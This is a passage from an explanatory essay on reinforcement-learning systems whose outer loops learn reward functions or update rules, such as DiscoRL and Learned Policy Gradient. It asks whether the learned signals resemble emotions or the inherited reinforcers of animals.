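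Key-Box turns the three objects into boxes and adds a key that the agent must pick up before opening any box. The key gives no extrinsic reward. The agent, key and boxes start each episode in new random positions, which makes more than three billion possible situations, and a life lasts 5,000 episodes. Agents that learned from the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. The boxes' values changed from life to life, but the agent always needed the key first, so the reward function could encode this.

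In Non-stationary ABC, object A starts out worth 1 and C worth −1, and the two values swap every 250 episodes of a 1,000-episode life. B is always worth −0.5. Agents with the learned reward recovered from the swaps faster than the others. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap at episode 500, while the agent's preferred object was still worth 1. This made the agent's choices more random, so it had less to unlearn when the swap came.

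The one-parameter agent from the worked example shows why this helps. Its learning step is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of its preferred action. This is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.21 at p = 0.7, so the less committed agent learns about 21 times as fast from the same difference in reward. An agent that is almost certain of its choice hardly ever tries the alternative.

### What passes from one agent to the next

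The learned rewards depended on the reward network's memory. The agent's policy receives only the current state of the grid, so its only record of which objects it tried in earlier episodes is whatever slow changes those episodes made to θ. The reward network receives the agent's whole lifetime history, so it can steer the agent towards whichever of A and C remains untried. This is why performance suffered when Zheng and colleagues limited the network to the current step. Performance also suffered when they replaced the lifetime return with the return from one episode, because an outer loop with that objective penalises a losing first visit to A.

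The outer loop could instead pass on behaviour directly, and Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that do this. RL² trains a policy with a memory across many lives and then uses it in new ones. MAML looks for starting parameters that an agent can adapt to a new task in a few updates. Both did well from the beginning of a life because their agents already knew how to move around, whereas an agent with a learned reward starts out behaving randomly. Agents with the learned reward eventually overtook MAML and roughly matched RL², but RL² performed better overall. Passing on behaviour can therefore work better when the task and the agent's body stay the same.

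The learned reward did better than RL² and MAML when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues gave the reward from Random ABC to agents whose controls were reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down, and to agents with four additional diagonal moves. It helped both. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls because they had learned the old ones, and there was no clear way to apply their policies to agents with extra moves. The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly and use an estimate of future reward to judge each action.

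Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying a reward captures what to do and a policy captures how to do it. The learned reward responded to where the agent went, whichever action took it there. This is good evidence that the reward was not just the old agents' behaviour in another form. However, every transfer test used the same room, three objects and ranges of values, so the tests don't show how the reward would treat an unfamiliar object.

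### Newer experiments

These are small experiments from 2020, and no larger repeat seems to have appeared by November 2026. Pappalardo and colleagues moved to a more demanding setting, the simulated robot arm, but they measured success and did not analyse what the reward encoded. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also evaluates a reward by performance, in this case how well the resulting policy generalises.

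The closest recent study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), searched for rewards in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The reward is much simpler than a neural network. It has four needs, modelled on bodily needs, and each falls when a particular event occurs: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. The agent gets a reward when its total need falls. The search chose twelve numbers, which set how much each need matters, how far its event relieves it and how fast it grows back. Each candidate reward's score was the average success rate of new agents over all their training on two tasks, so it favoured fast learning, much as the lifetime return does.

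The reward that Metoyer selected with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, is easy to interpret. It rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode. It also rewards new views, and the need for these takes about 258 steps to refill. Both tasks involve fetching a key and opening a door, and Metoyer thinks the reward fits that sequence. A random search with the same budget found a reward that did about as well on these two tasks. This may be because only a few choices matter: whether to reward pickups and openings, and whether to let those needs refill. About one random guess in sixteen would get all of them right.

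Metoyer then tested the CMA-ES reward on a third task, which has several doors and was not used in the search. Agents trained with it succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts on average over their training, compared with less than 1 per cent for agents with only the extrinsic reward and 6 per cent for agents with a novelty bonus. However, only 4 of the 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably, whereas all 20 agents trained with a hand-built reward did. That reward was given only for exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door.

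The reward also failed badly when Metoyer added an action that set every need to zero without penalty. All 20 agents had solved one task without this action, but only 4 solved it when the action was available, and average success fell from 83 to 14 per cent. Agents with no intrinsic reward had managed 29 per cent. Three of the needs never refill, so after one use of the action the agent gets no further intrinsic reward for handling keys and doors in that episode. Metoyer attributes the failure to the search, which could select only against failures that occurred in its own environments, none of which contained this shortcut. The same should apply to the 2020 rewards, whose training also covered a narrow range of situations. Metoyer published the main tests before running the search, which makes the results more credible, but the study used only one unseen task and one type of learner.

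### Curiosity, aversion and restlessness

Some researchers have deliberately looked for parallels between learned rewards and emotions. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from evaluating one's situation on several dimensions, such as its novelty, its pleasantness and one's power to cope with it. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) used genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best formulas, to evolve rewards for agents that caught prey in grid worlds. Five useful signals emerged: the expected immediate extrinsic reward of an action, its long-term value, its value relative to the best action, the predictability of its outcome, and the novelty of a state. Combinations of these signals also helped agents in larger worlds based on Pac-Man. Sequeira and colleagues argue that the signals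 correspond to dimensions of human appraisal. Novelty has an obvious match, but none of the five signals directly measures control over a situation, so a match with coping depends on interpretation. The resemblance is also partly due to the researchers' choice of inputs, since they supplied quantities such as visit counts and value estimates for the formulas to use. In an earlier study, *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2011), they had designed four reward features to represent appraisal dimensions and optimised only the weights.

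Zheng and colleagues gave their network no ready-made measure of novelty, which makes it more surprising that its rewards look like curiosity, aversion and restlessness. On a deflationary reading, the reward is only a history-dependent teaching signal, a number the update rule uses to make recent actions more or less likely. The way the reward affects behaviour supports this reading. The policy does not receive the reward as an input, so the reward can affect the agent only by changing θ, which happens every few steps. If an experimenter froze θ, even a strongly negative reward would not change what the agent does. The forager's warning signal, by contrast, changes its behaviour immediately.

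Zheng and colleagues use the word curiosity, and it has some merit. The reward made agents look for information that would help them later. B's value is uncertain, as A's is, but the reward never encouraged agents to find it out, because B could not turn out to be worth choosing. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) proposes that human curiosity is an emotion that arises when someone appraises a gap in their knowledge as relevant, novel and manageable, among other things. Ignoring B looks a little like a judgement of relevance, but the agent made no such judgement, because the outer loop had already shaped the reward over earlier lives so that it did not encourage investigating B.

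*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers a stricter test by identifying four standard ingredients of computational curiosity: a model that learns to predict the environment, updates to that model during the interaction, a reward for the system's improvement, and actions chosen in view of that reward. Nothing in the design of the 2020 reward measures whether the agent is getting better at predicting its world. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that chooses its own goals by looking for positive surprise and loses interest in a goal once it reliably reaches it. By contrast, the agent in Empty Rooms keeps going back to the same square for the rest of its life, because it explored only to find that square.

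Gershman also argues that learned rewards of this kind are not truly subjective, because the outer loop ties them to an external measure of performance. That alone is a weak reason to reject the label, since natural selection ties animal curiosity to reproduction in much the same way. The agent's failure to lose interest in the goal is a stronger reason to reject it.

The case for aversion rests on object B. The learned reward for trips to B was negative throughout, yet it encouraged agents to try A, which can carry a penalty twice as large. It therefore distinguished an object that was always bad from one that only might be. However, the reward network also takes the extrinsic reward as input, so some of the negative signal may just repeat the loss from touching B. The published plots sum the reward over each trip, so they don't show whether the negative reward came on the way to B or on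 arrival.

The minus sign is also weaker evidence of aversion than it looks. An actor-critic agent compares the return it got with the return it expected, so a negative return can strengthen an action if the agent expected something worse. B only has to score lower than the alternatives for the agent to learn to avoid it. These worlds also gave the agent little chance to show the behaviour we associate with aversion. B never moved, and touching it ended the episode, so the agent never had to flee from B or abandon something valuable because B was near. The results therefore support little more than a learned preference against B.

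The change in reward before the swap is the hardest of the three to dismiss. The intrinsic reward began to steer the agent away from an object that still gave the maximum extrinsic reward, so it can't have been copying the extrinsic reward. The agent also became less settled before anything in the room had changed, which is roughly what we would expect of a restless animal. Zheng and colleagues did give agents in this world a larger bonus for varied behaviour than in the other three worlds, but it applied throughout life and does not explain the timing.

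A simpler explanation, though, is that the reward network counted episodes and penalised the agent's preferred choice when a swap was due. The swaps came at the same points in every life, and the network's input showed when each episode ended. Varying the interval between swaps, or leaving one out, would test this. If the reward still turned negative at the usual time when no swap was coming, the network would be relying on the episode count. If it began to respond to signs in the room that a swap was near, restlessness would be a better description.

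## How can the learning rule itself be learned?

In the 2020 grid worlds, the outer loop shaped the reward, and a hand-designed learning rule turned that reward into changes in the agent. An outer loop can shape the learning rule too. The agent can then learn from the task's own score, and the rule for learning from that score passes from one agent to the next.

### What an update rule fixes

Besides strengthening whatever came before a reward, most update rules train the agent to predict something, usually the value of a situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. They use this prediction to judge the agent's actions.

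Suppose the forager walks down a corridor of three squares towards a harmful object that takes away one point, with γ = 0.9. All its values start at zero. When it reaches the object, the value of the last square moves towards −1. On later trips, the middle square's value moves towards 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, because it leads to a square worth −1, and the first square's value moves towards −0.81. The forager then predicts the harm as soon as it enters the corridor. Bootstrapping means using a later prediction as the target for an earlier one in this way. The forager also uses the values to change its policy, making actions that turn out better than predicted more likely and those that turn out worse less likely.

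The designer of such a rule has decided what the agent predicts, which target each prediction moves towards, and how the predictions change the policy. The first two decisions are hard to separate because what a prediction means depends on its target. The forager's output means "expected return" only because its targets combine rewards and later predictions in a particular way.

If a neural network with parameters η supplies the targets, an outer loop can make all of these decisions by adjusting η. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) adjusts the network that sets the targets while a single agent is learning its task, so the rule's history is limited to that agent's life. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) treats each candidate rule as a program and uses evolution to search for better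 ones. The systems below instead learn a network over many agents' lives.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presented Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) as the first method to learn an entire update rule, including what to predict. For each situation, an agent trained by LPG outputs its action probabilities and a vector y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. Every 20 steps, the LPG network runs backwards over the agent's recent experience. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of an episode, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and y for the current and next situations. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's parameters then move in the direction

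Δθ ∝ average of [π̂ · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) − α_y ∇_θ D(y_θ(s), ŷ)].

The first term makes the chosen action more likely when π̂ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second moves y towards its target. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and α_y sets the strength of the second term. The network never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so the same rule can train agents with different observations and actions.

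Learning such a rule is difficult because the policy can't benefit from y until y means something, and nothing pushes the outer loop to give y a meaning until the policy can benefit from it. Oh and colleagues needed several stabilising techniques to overcome this problem. They trained LPG on 15 toy environments, which were either small grid worlds with good and bad objects or chains of choices in which the first action decided a reward at the end.

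To find out what y represented, they fixed an agent's policy in new grid worlds, let LPG update only y, and trained a small network to predict the true values from y. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of a standard value function. It could also predict values for lower discount factors, which a single number can't store. The outer loop had therefore learned something like a value function, but with more information, without anyone specifying one. A variant that was given a standard value function, and learned only how to update the policy, did much worse in the training environments. On Atari games, which weren't used to train LPG, new agents beat human scores on 14 games but did worse overall than A2C, a standard actor-critic method.

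### The agent and the meta-network in DiscoRL

DiscoRL applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Each agent has five outputs:

| Output | What it is | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| y(s) | 600 numbers for the situation, with no preset meaning | Meta-network |
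| z(s, a) | 600 numbers for each possible action, with no preset meaning | Meta-network |
| q(s, a) | Expected return after each action | Hand-designed rule |
| p(s, a) | The agent's own policy one step later | The agent's next policy |

The split between y and z allows for the two usual kinds of value function, one for situations and one for actions, but requires neither. The designers fixed the meanings of q and p so that the outer loop could be used mainly to find something new for y and z to represent.

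The meta-network is the learned rule. It takes a short stretch of the agent's experience, consisting of the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's outputs at each step. It processes this backwards, so later events can affect the targets for earlier steps, and produces the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then takes a gradient step to reduce the loss

L(θ) = average of [D(π̂, π_θ(s)) + D(ŷ, y_θ(s)) + D(ẑ, z_θ(s, a)) + L_aux],

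where L_aux does the same for q and p. Here D(target, output) is the sum, over all categories, of target × log(target/output). It is zero when the two distributions match.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the meta-network outputs the target 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, the loss changes each action's score by its target probability minus its current probability, here +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22 and 0.16. The agent's y and z also move toward their targets, though no one can say in advance what a target for y represents.

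### Discovery across 128 agents

The meta-network starts with random parameters, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. It is trained to maximise the average extrinsic return of the agents that learn under it. As in the one-parameter example, the meta-gradient is the effect of η on the agent's parameters multiplied by the effect of those parameters on the agent's return. Oh and colleagues computed the effect of η by backpropagating through a window of 20 updates that slides along the agent's life, compared with 5 updates in the 2020 reward experiments. They estimated the effect of the agent's parameters on return with an ordinary actor-critic method, using a separate value function that they discarded after discovery.

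To learn the rule they call Disco57, Oh and colleagues ran 128 agents in parallel on 57 Atari games and averaged the meta-gradients over all of them. A change to η that helped in one game but hurt in most others would tend to cancel out. Each agent trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, and was then replaced by a new agent with fresh parameters. The population therefore always contained both beginners and experienced agents, and the rule had to work for both. The objective is the return agents earn at their current stage, not the lifetime return that Zheng and colleagues used, so the system relies on this mix of agents to encourage fast learning.

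The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or three lifetimes of 200 million steps each. The total across 57 games was about 34 billion steps. Storing and differentiating through so many updates took considerable engineering, including recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

### How well the discovered rule works

After discovery, Oh and colleagues froze η and trained new agents from scratch. On the 57 Atari games, Disco57 scored 13.86. They rescaled each game's result so that random play counts as 0 and a human reference player as 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. On that half, the agents therefore improved on random play by an average of almost 14 times as much as the human did. Disco57 scored higher than any hand-designed method in their comparison, including MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

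The agents were new, but the rule had been shaped on the same 57 games, so transfer to other environments is a stricter test. Without further changes to η, Disco57 also did well on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Adding both to the training environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Oh and colleagues also tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not among either rule's training environments and which differ greatly from Atari in what the agent observes and can do. The rule improved as they added more varied training environments.

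The results depend on using the rule in roughly the conditions in which it was learned. In *GREMLIN* (2026), the independent researcher Octave Gaspard tried Disco103 with much smaller networks, which read a game's memory instead of its images, and trained them for only 4 million steps. Disco103 beat DQN, a standard method from 2015, on two of six tasks and lost on the other four. On the Atari game Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, against 9.18 for DQN. With five agents per task and wide variation between them, these results can't settle which rule is better, but they show that Disco103 isn't better everywhere.

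To see which parts of DiscoRL mattered, Oh and colleagues repeated the discovery process without some of them. The resulting rule performed worse on Atari when they removed y and z, when they removed q, when they removed p, and when they used smaller agents during discovery. The loss from removing y and z shows that the outer loop had learned to use them. The loss from removing q counts against any claim that the system discovers everything for itself, because q is a hand-designed action-value function and would have made little difference if the outer loop could easily have built its own out of z.

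They also ran discovery on 57 simple grid-world tasks, extending the kind used for LPG, and the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. The meta-network's design was the same, so the difference came from the environments in which the agents had trained.

DiscoRL does not discover its reward. The meta-network receives the game's score as an input at every step, and q estimates how much of that score is still to come. So η determines how agents learn from outcomes that the game's designers have already defined as good or bad. In this respect DiscoRL inherits less than the 2020 reward function, which could make an agent pursue things that earned no points.

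### What the predictions carry

Oh and colleagues examined Disco57 to find out what y and z had come to represent. They plotted the predictions during games and saw spikes shortly before important events, such as large rewards and changes in policy entropy. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over its actions, so it falls as the agent comes to favour one action and rises as more actions seem equally good.

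Spikes in a few plots could be coincidental, so Oh and colleagues also trained networks to forecast future events from the agent's outputs. Networks given the predictions y and z forecast large rewards and future policy entropy better than networks given the policy and the value function, so y and z carry information that these standard outputs do not.

They also measured which parts of the screen most affected each output. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the policy responded mainly to nearby enemies and the value function to the scoreboard. The learned predictions responded to distant enemies, which did not yet matter for the next action but soon would.

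The meta-network relies heavily on these predictions. Changing a prediction at a later step changes the targets for earlier ones, so the rule has its own kind of bootstrapping. When Oh and colleagues prevented the predictions from influencing the updates, agents learned much less well.

### The nearest thing to an affective signal

Oh and colleagues do not discuss emotion, but y and z are closer to an affective signal than anything in the earlier systems. The learned reward of 2020 came from outside the agent, which had no access to it. The agent's own network produces y and z from what it currently observes, and they change before an important event happens. They also anticipate how decided the agent itself is about to be. Like the monkeys' fear, they depend on both inheritance and experience. A new agent's predictions are random and carry information only after it has played, but the inherited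 η determines what kind of information they will carry.

Anticipation alone is weak evidence, because an ordinary value function also provides it for the forager in the corridor. DiscoRL is unusual because no engineer decided what y and z should anticipate.

However, y and z lack much of what made the forager's signal resemble fear. The policy does not take them as input, so, like the learned reward of 2020, they affect behaviour only through learning. They contribute to the policy's targets, and training the agent to predict them changes network layers that the policy also uses. Fear, as Cosmides and Tooby describe it, alters perception, memory, attention and movement within moments, whereas the predictions in DiscoRL alter only learning, which changes behaviour slowly.

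They also have no valence, meaning that nothing marks them as good or bad. A value of −0.9 is worse than 0, but no arrangement of 600 numbers is better than another. In DiscoRL, good and bad are defined by the reward and q, which the designers supplied. Similar spikes occur before large rewards and before changes in entropy. An observer might call the spikes before rewards excitement, but that label makes little sense for the spikes before entropy changes.

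It is also unclear whether the spikes track rewards. Something on the screen usually precedes a large reward, and the predictions might respond only to that. An experimenter could test this by changing the value of an event without changing how it looks. If the spikes faded as the event lost its value, they would be tracking what matters to the agent's score, but if they continued, the agent would only have learned to expect the event.

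### A state that lasts for one agent's life

DiscoRL's meta-network also has a longer-term memory, which it updates each time the agent learns and keeps until the agent's life ends. One might compare this memory to a mood, because it changes how the agent learns from whatever happens next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied it in Disco103 by altering it while leaving η unchanged.

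In one experiment with Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball, Luo multiplied all the rewards by constants from 0.001 to 1,000, which does not change the best way to play. With its memory intact, Disco103 got at least 80 per cent of the way from random to perfect play across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that level only for constants of 1 or more. In a version of Breakout, resetting the memory made no such difference.

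The memory was still useful after it stopped changing. In a larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.97 with an intact memory, 0.95 when Luo froze it after 400 updates, and 0.79 when Luo kept resetting it to zero.

Luo also transplanted one agent's memory into another. Normally a new agent starts with a blank memory, and its predecessor's memory is lost. When the recipient's rewards were very small, a memory from an agent used to equally small rewards worked well, with a score of about 0.90. A memory from an agent used to very large rewards gave 0.53 if it could adapt to the recipient's experience, and only 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after every update. A transplanted memory could therefore do serious harm when the two agents' circumstances differed.

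These experiments suggest that the memory helps the rule adjust to the size of rewards. A mood would have to reflect something more, such as whether things had been going well or badly, which Luo did not test. The study also used very small games, which make the interventions easy to interpret but do not show how the memory behaves in the environments where the rule was learned.

### Learning a rule from random worlds

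If a rule depends on the worlds its agents lived in, it matters what those worlds have to be like. *GREMLIN*, from November 2026, used DiscoRL's method but replaced the human-designed games with sixteen games generated by random neural networks. In each game, a list of 32 numbers describes the agent's situation, and the agent chooses one of four actions at each of 128 steps. One random network determines how the numbers change. A second picks a preferred action for each situation, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes any other action. A third scores the resulting situation, adding or subtracting up to half a point. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learner could beat simple habits, such as always repeating the same action.

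Thirty-two agents learned in parallel, with lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps. The whole process took about 225 million steps, around 150 times fewer than the best Disco57 rule needed. Gaspard then trained new agents on 26 games: the 16 generated ones, 4 more generated ones that the rule had not been trained on, and 6 designed by people. On all 26, agents did better on average under the trained rule than under its untrained version. On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely, the average score rose from −185 with the untrained rule to 47 with the trained one. DQN scored 188 on LunarLander and did better than the trained rule on every other game except one of the 4 additional generated ones.

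The results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, and the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard could run the outer loop only once, so another run might produce a much better or worse rule.

Nothing in these worlds resembles food, danger or a rival. A random network determines which actions are rewarded in which situations, yet some of what the rule acquired there helped agents land a spacecraft. This is awkward for anyone who expects an outer loop to produce something like Cosmides and Tooby's emotions, which evolve in response to particular situations that recur over generations. The generated games have hardly any situations in common, but they share a general form, in which actions have consequences and the agent can find out which ones are rewarded. The rule seems to have adapted to that form.

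### Learning alongside partners who also learn

Disco103 came from environments in which only one agent was learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026), Luo and Li used it to train agents whose partners were also learning, so each agent's environment changed partly because of its own actions.

Their main method separates an agent's own progress from its partner's. They saved both agents before and after training and tested all four combinations of old and new. In a navigation task, the trained pair scored 1.07 higher than the untrained pair, but the trained agent with its untrained partner scored 0.12 lower than the untrained pair. The agent had seemed to improve because its partner made up for its slight decline.

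The results changed with longer training. After about a million steps of navigation, Disco103 earned a slightly higher return than MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, both with its original partner and with unfamiliar ones. But with unfamiliar partners it completed the task in only 46 per cent of attempts, against 95 per cent for MAPPO. Luo and Li suggest that the Disco103 pairs had learned to get close to their goals without both agents reaching them.

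Disco103 did better in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with and 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, who often got in its way. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li present their results as scaling laws, a strong term for findings from a few simulated tasks, most with 12 groups of paired runs.

Luo and Li report that Disco103's 600-category predictions, y and z, drifted close to maximum entropy in these tasks, meaning they were spread almost evenly over the categories and carried little information. They give the entropy as 8.485 nats, but a single distribution over 600 categories cannot exceed about 6.40, so the figure must combine several outputs or contain an error. If the general finding is right, the predictions that spiked before large rewards in Atari became almost uniform when the agent had a learning partner.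 According to Luo and Li, they were still useful because they kept the policy from collapsing into a narrow set of actions. It is hard to interpret a signal as anticipation, let alone emotion, when it helps in this way without tracking anything in the world.

### Learning a rule for dealing with opponents

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that includes other learners in the outer loop from the start. Its main test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Players who each improve their own score, treating the other's behaviour as fixed, often end up always defecting.

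The agent's policy is a set of probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After every match, the rule receives only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and outputs a change to each probability. In training, a lifetime starts from a random policy and lasts 100 matches. Lee and colleagues score a lifetime by averaging how well the agent's policies do over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, so to score well a rule has to improve the agent's results quickly and sustain them.

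They avoid differentiating through the agents' learning, because small changes can grow explosively when two learners react to each other. Instead, they add random noise to the rule's outputs and run four lifetimes from the same starting policies. If one lifetime goes better than the average of the other three, they adjust η to make that lifetime's noisy outputs more likely. This resembles Pappalardo's black-box method for rewards.

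During training the agent met copies of itself, simple learners that each improved their own score, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In later rounds, Lee and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to this group.

At first, DUOS and a simple learner both cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the simple learner was cooperating 93 per cent of the time and DUOS only 16 per cent, so DUOS had led its opponent into being exploited. Against a copy of itself, DUOS and its opponent cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes against the simple learner with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match, the simple learner cooperated only 14 per cent of the time. Its cooperation therefore depended on DUOS continuing to change in response to it.

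In tournaments across five games, DUOS had the highest average score, although it came first in only one. It won the prisoner's dilemma tournament despite losing six of its eight match-ups, because the tournament counted total points, not victories. In Coin Game, a larger grid game, Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler rule that could only shrink or reverse the standard policy-gradient step. The learned rule left the step almost unchanged, which means the outer loop had found nothing better than the ordinary hand-designed method.

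## How closely do the two loops match inheritance and learning in animals?

The structural version of the history requirement is that a creature with emotions learns quickly within its own life, and that a slower, inherited layer sets the terms of that learning. Whether nested training meets this requirement depends on what animals inherit, what they learn, and which of the two the meta-parameters η resemble.

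### What genes and experience each contribute

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will act to escape or avoid. The emotion depends partly on whether the reward or punisher arrives, stops or fails to arrive. The sound of a bus approaching fast produces fear, and escaping the bus produces relief. Not getting an expected reward produces anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't.

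A sweet taste, a pleasant touch and pain are rewarding or punishing without any learning. Rolls calls such outcomes primary reinforcers. He thinks there may be about 100 of them, that different genes specify each one, and that each produces its own kind of affective state, so missing out on ice cream differs from missing out on touch. Other things become rewarding or punishing by association, as the sight of food does once an animal has tasted it. The animal first learns which sights and sounds go with a primary reinforcer, and then which actions will obtain or avoid it.

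Animals probably inherit rewards beyond those tied to bodily needs. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. Singh and colleagues review evidence that exploration does not fit this theory. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without being repeatedly paired with another reward, as a learned reward must be.

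Animals also inherit a readiness to learn some associations. *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* explains the preparedness hypothesis, which holds that fears learned in this way are slow to fade. It is less clear how much a fear of snakes depends on learning. The monkeys in Cook and Mineka's experiments were calm at first, but *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* describes captive-bred marmosets that feared real and fake snakes without ever having met a snake. According to *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, capuchin monkeys give alarm calls at live snakes at a month old, but need experience to recognise predators in more detail.

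Experience and circumstances also affect how strong a reaction is. Some birds flee from patterns that resemble another species' eyes, but their reaction varies with what they have learned, how hungry they are and how much light there is. Rolls describes a similar effect in which an animal that has eaten its fill of one food will still work for another.

### Do animals have a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a primary reinforcer is the reward function, which specifies the reward for each outcome. Researchers disagree about whether animals have anything like it. According to de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, the trouble is that reward in these programs is both the signal that updates the learner and what the learner is trying to maximise. An innate signal would need to be simple to update the learner, but what people ultimately want is often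 complex.

One answer, which he calls nativism, identifies reward with innate signals from primary reinforcers. He objects that this makes science and love only ways to trigger those signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be pressing a button that triggers them directly. Yet people see that sort of behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can resist it.

Another answer is the goal-based view, which he attributes to Juechems and Summerfield (2019), among others. On this view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. He objects that acquiring a new ultimate goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide.

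His own proposal separates the two jobs by treating innate reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value. The mind tries to estimate basic value from these signals, much as it uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although their innate response to sugar has not changed. He argues that standard value learning still works if the signals are right on average, but not if they are systematically wrong, as a sugar signal would be for someone whose basic value was healthy eating.

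Other researchers question how fixed the reward function is. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that people partly acquire it by associating new things with existing rewards and by adopting the incentives that others pursue. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, writes that the reward process is more plastic than researchers generally recognise.

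A reward can also vary even if the function that computes it is fixed. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a homeostatic theory in which an animal's drive grows as its body moves away from an ideal state, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Suppose the ideal energy level is 10 and the drive is the distance from 10. For an animal at level 4, a meal that adds 5 units reduces the drive from 6 to 1, so its reward is 5. For an animal at level 9, the same meal increases the drive from 1 to 4, so its reward is −3.

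The structural version requires only that something inherited shapes how the animal learns, so it does not depend on nativism. In De Font-Reaulx's account, reward signals are innate, and Rigoli suggests that the processes by which people acquire incentives may themselves have evolved. But the dispute affects which machines most resemble animals. The closest counterpart is a learned reward function if animals inherit reward signals, but a learned update rule may be closer if they mainly inherit ways of acquiring incentives.

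### One life, many lives and learned rules

Some systems learn a reward within a single lifetime, as the 2018 method did on video games. Such a system has no counterpart of phylogeny, because η and θ change together in one agent and no later agent inherits either. The process is more like a person acquiring new tastes. Zheng and colleagues note that this design can't encourage exploration across episodes or produce a reward that works for different agents.

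A process resembling evolution might nevertheless operate within one life. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) reviews theories in which patterns of brain activity vary, compete and get copied, and suggests that some of these patterns could represent reward functions. The immune system does something similar when its cells vary randomly and it copies the ones that recognise an invader. Hamidi and Deacon concede that such mechanisms in the brain remain hypothetical. Even if they exist, they are part of an individual's development, and the structural version also requires a layer that the individual inherits.

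A reward function learned over many lifetimes provides that layer. It determines what the agent values, so it is the closest counterpart to Rolls's primary reinforcers. The 2020 reward also has something like preparedness. In Random ABC, an agent's experience with object A affected whether the reward later encouraged it to return to A, but the reward discouraged visits to B throughout.

By contrast, an agent with a learned update rule inherits a way of learning, but the task's score determines what it values. If the rule works like Learned Policy Gradient (Oh et al., 2020), the agent also cannot inherit anything like the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes. That rule never receives the agent's observations, so it cannot treat a snake and a flower differently. The rule is more like the general ability that lets a mouse learn that a sound predicts cheese. An engineer could give the rule observations,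 but it might then stop working for agents that observe different things.

### Starting a life

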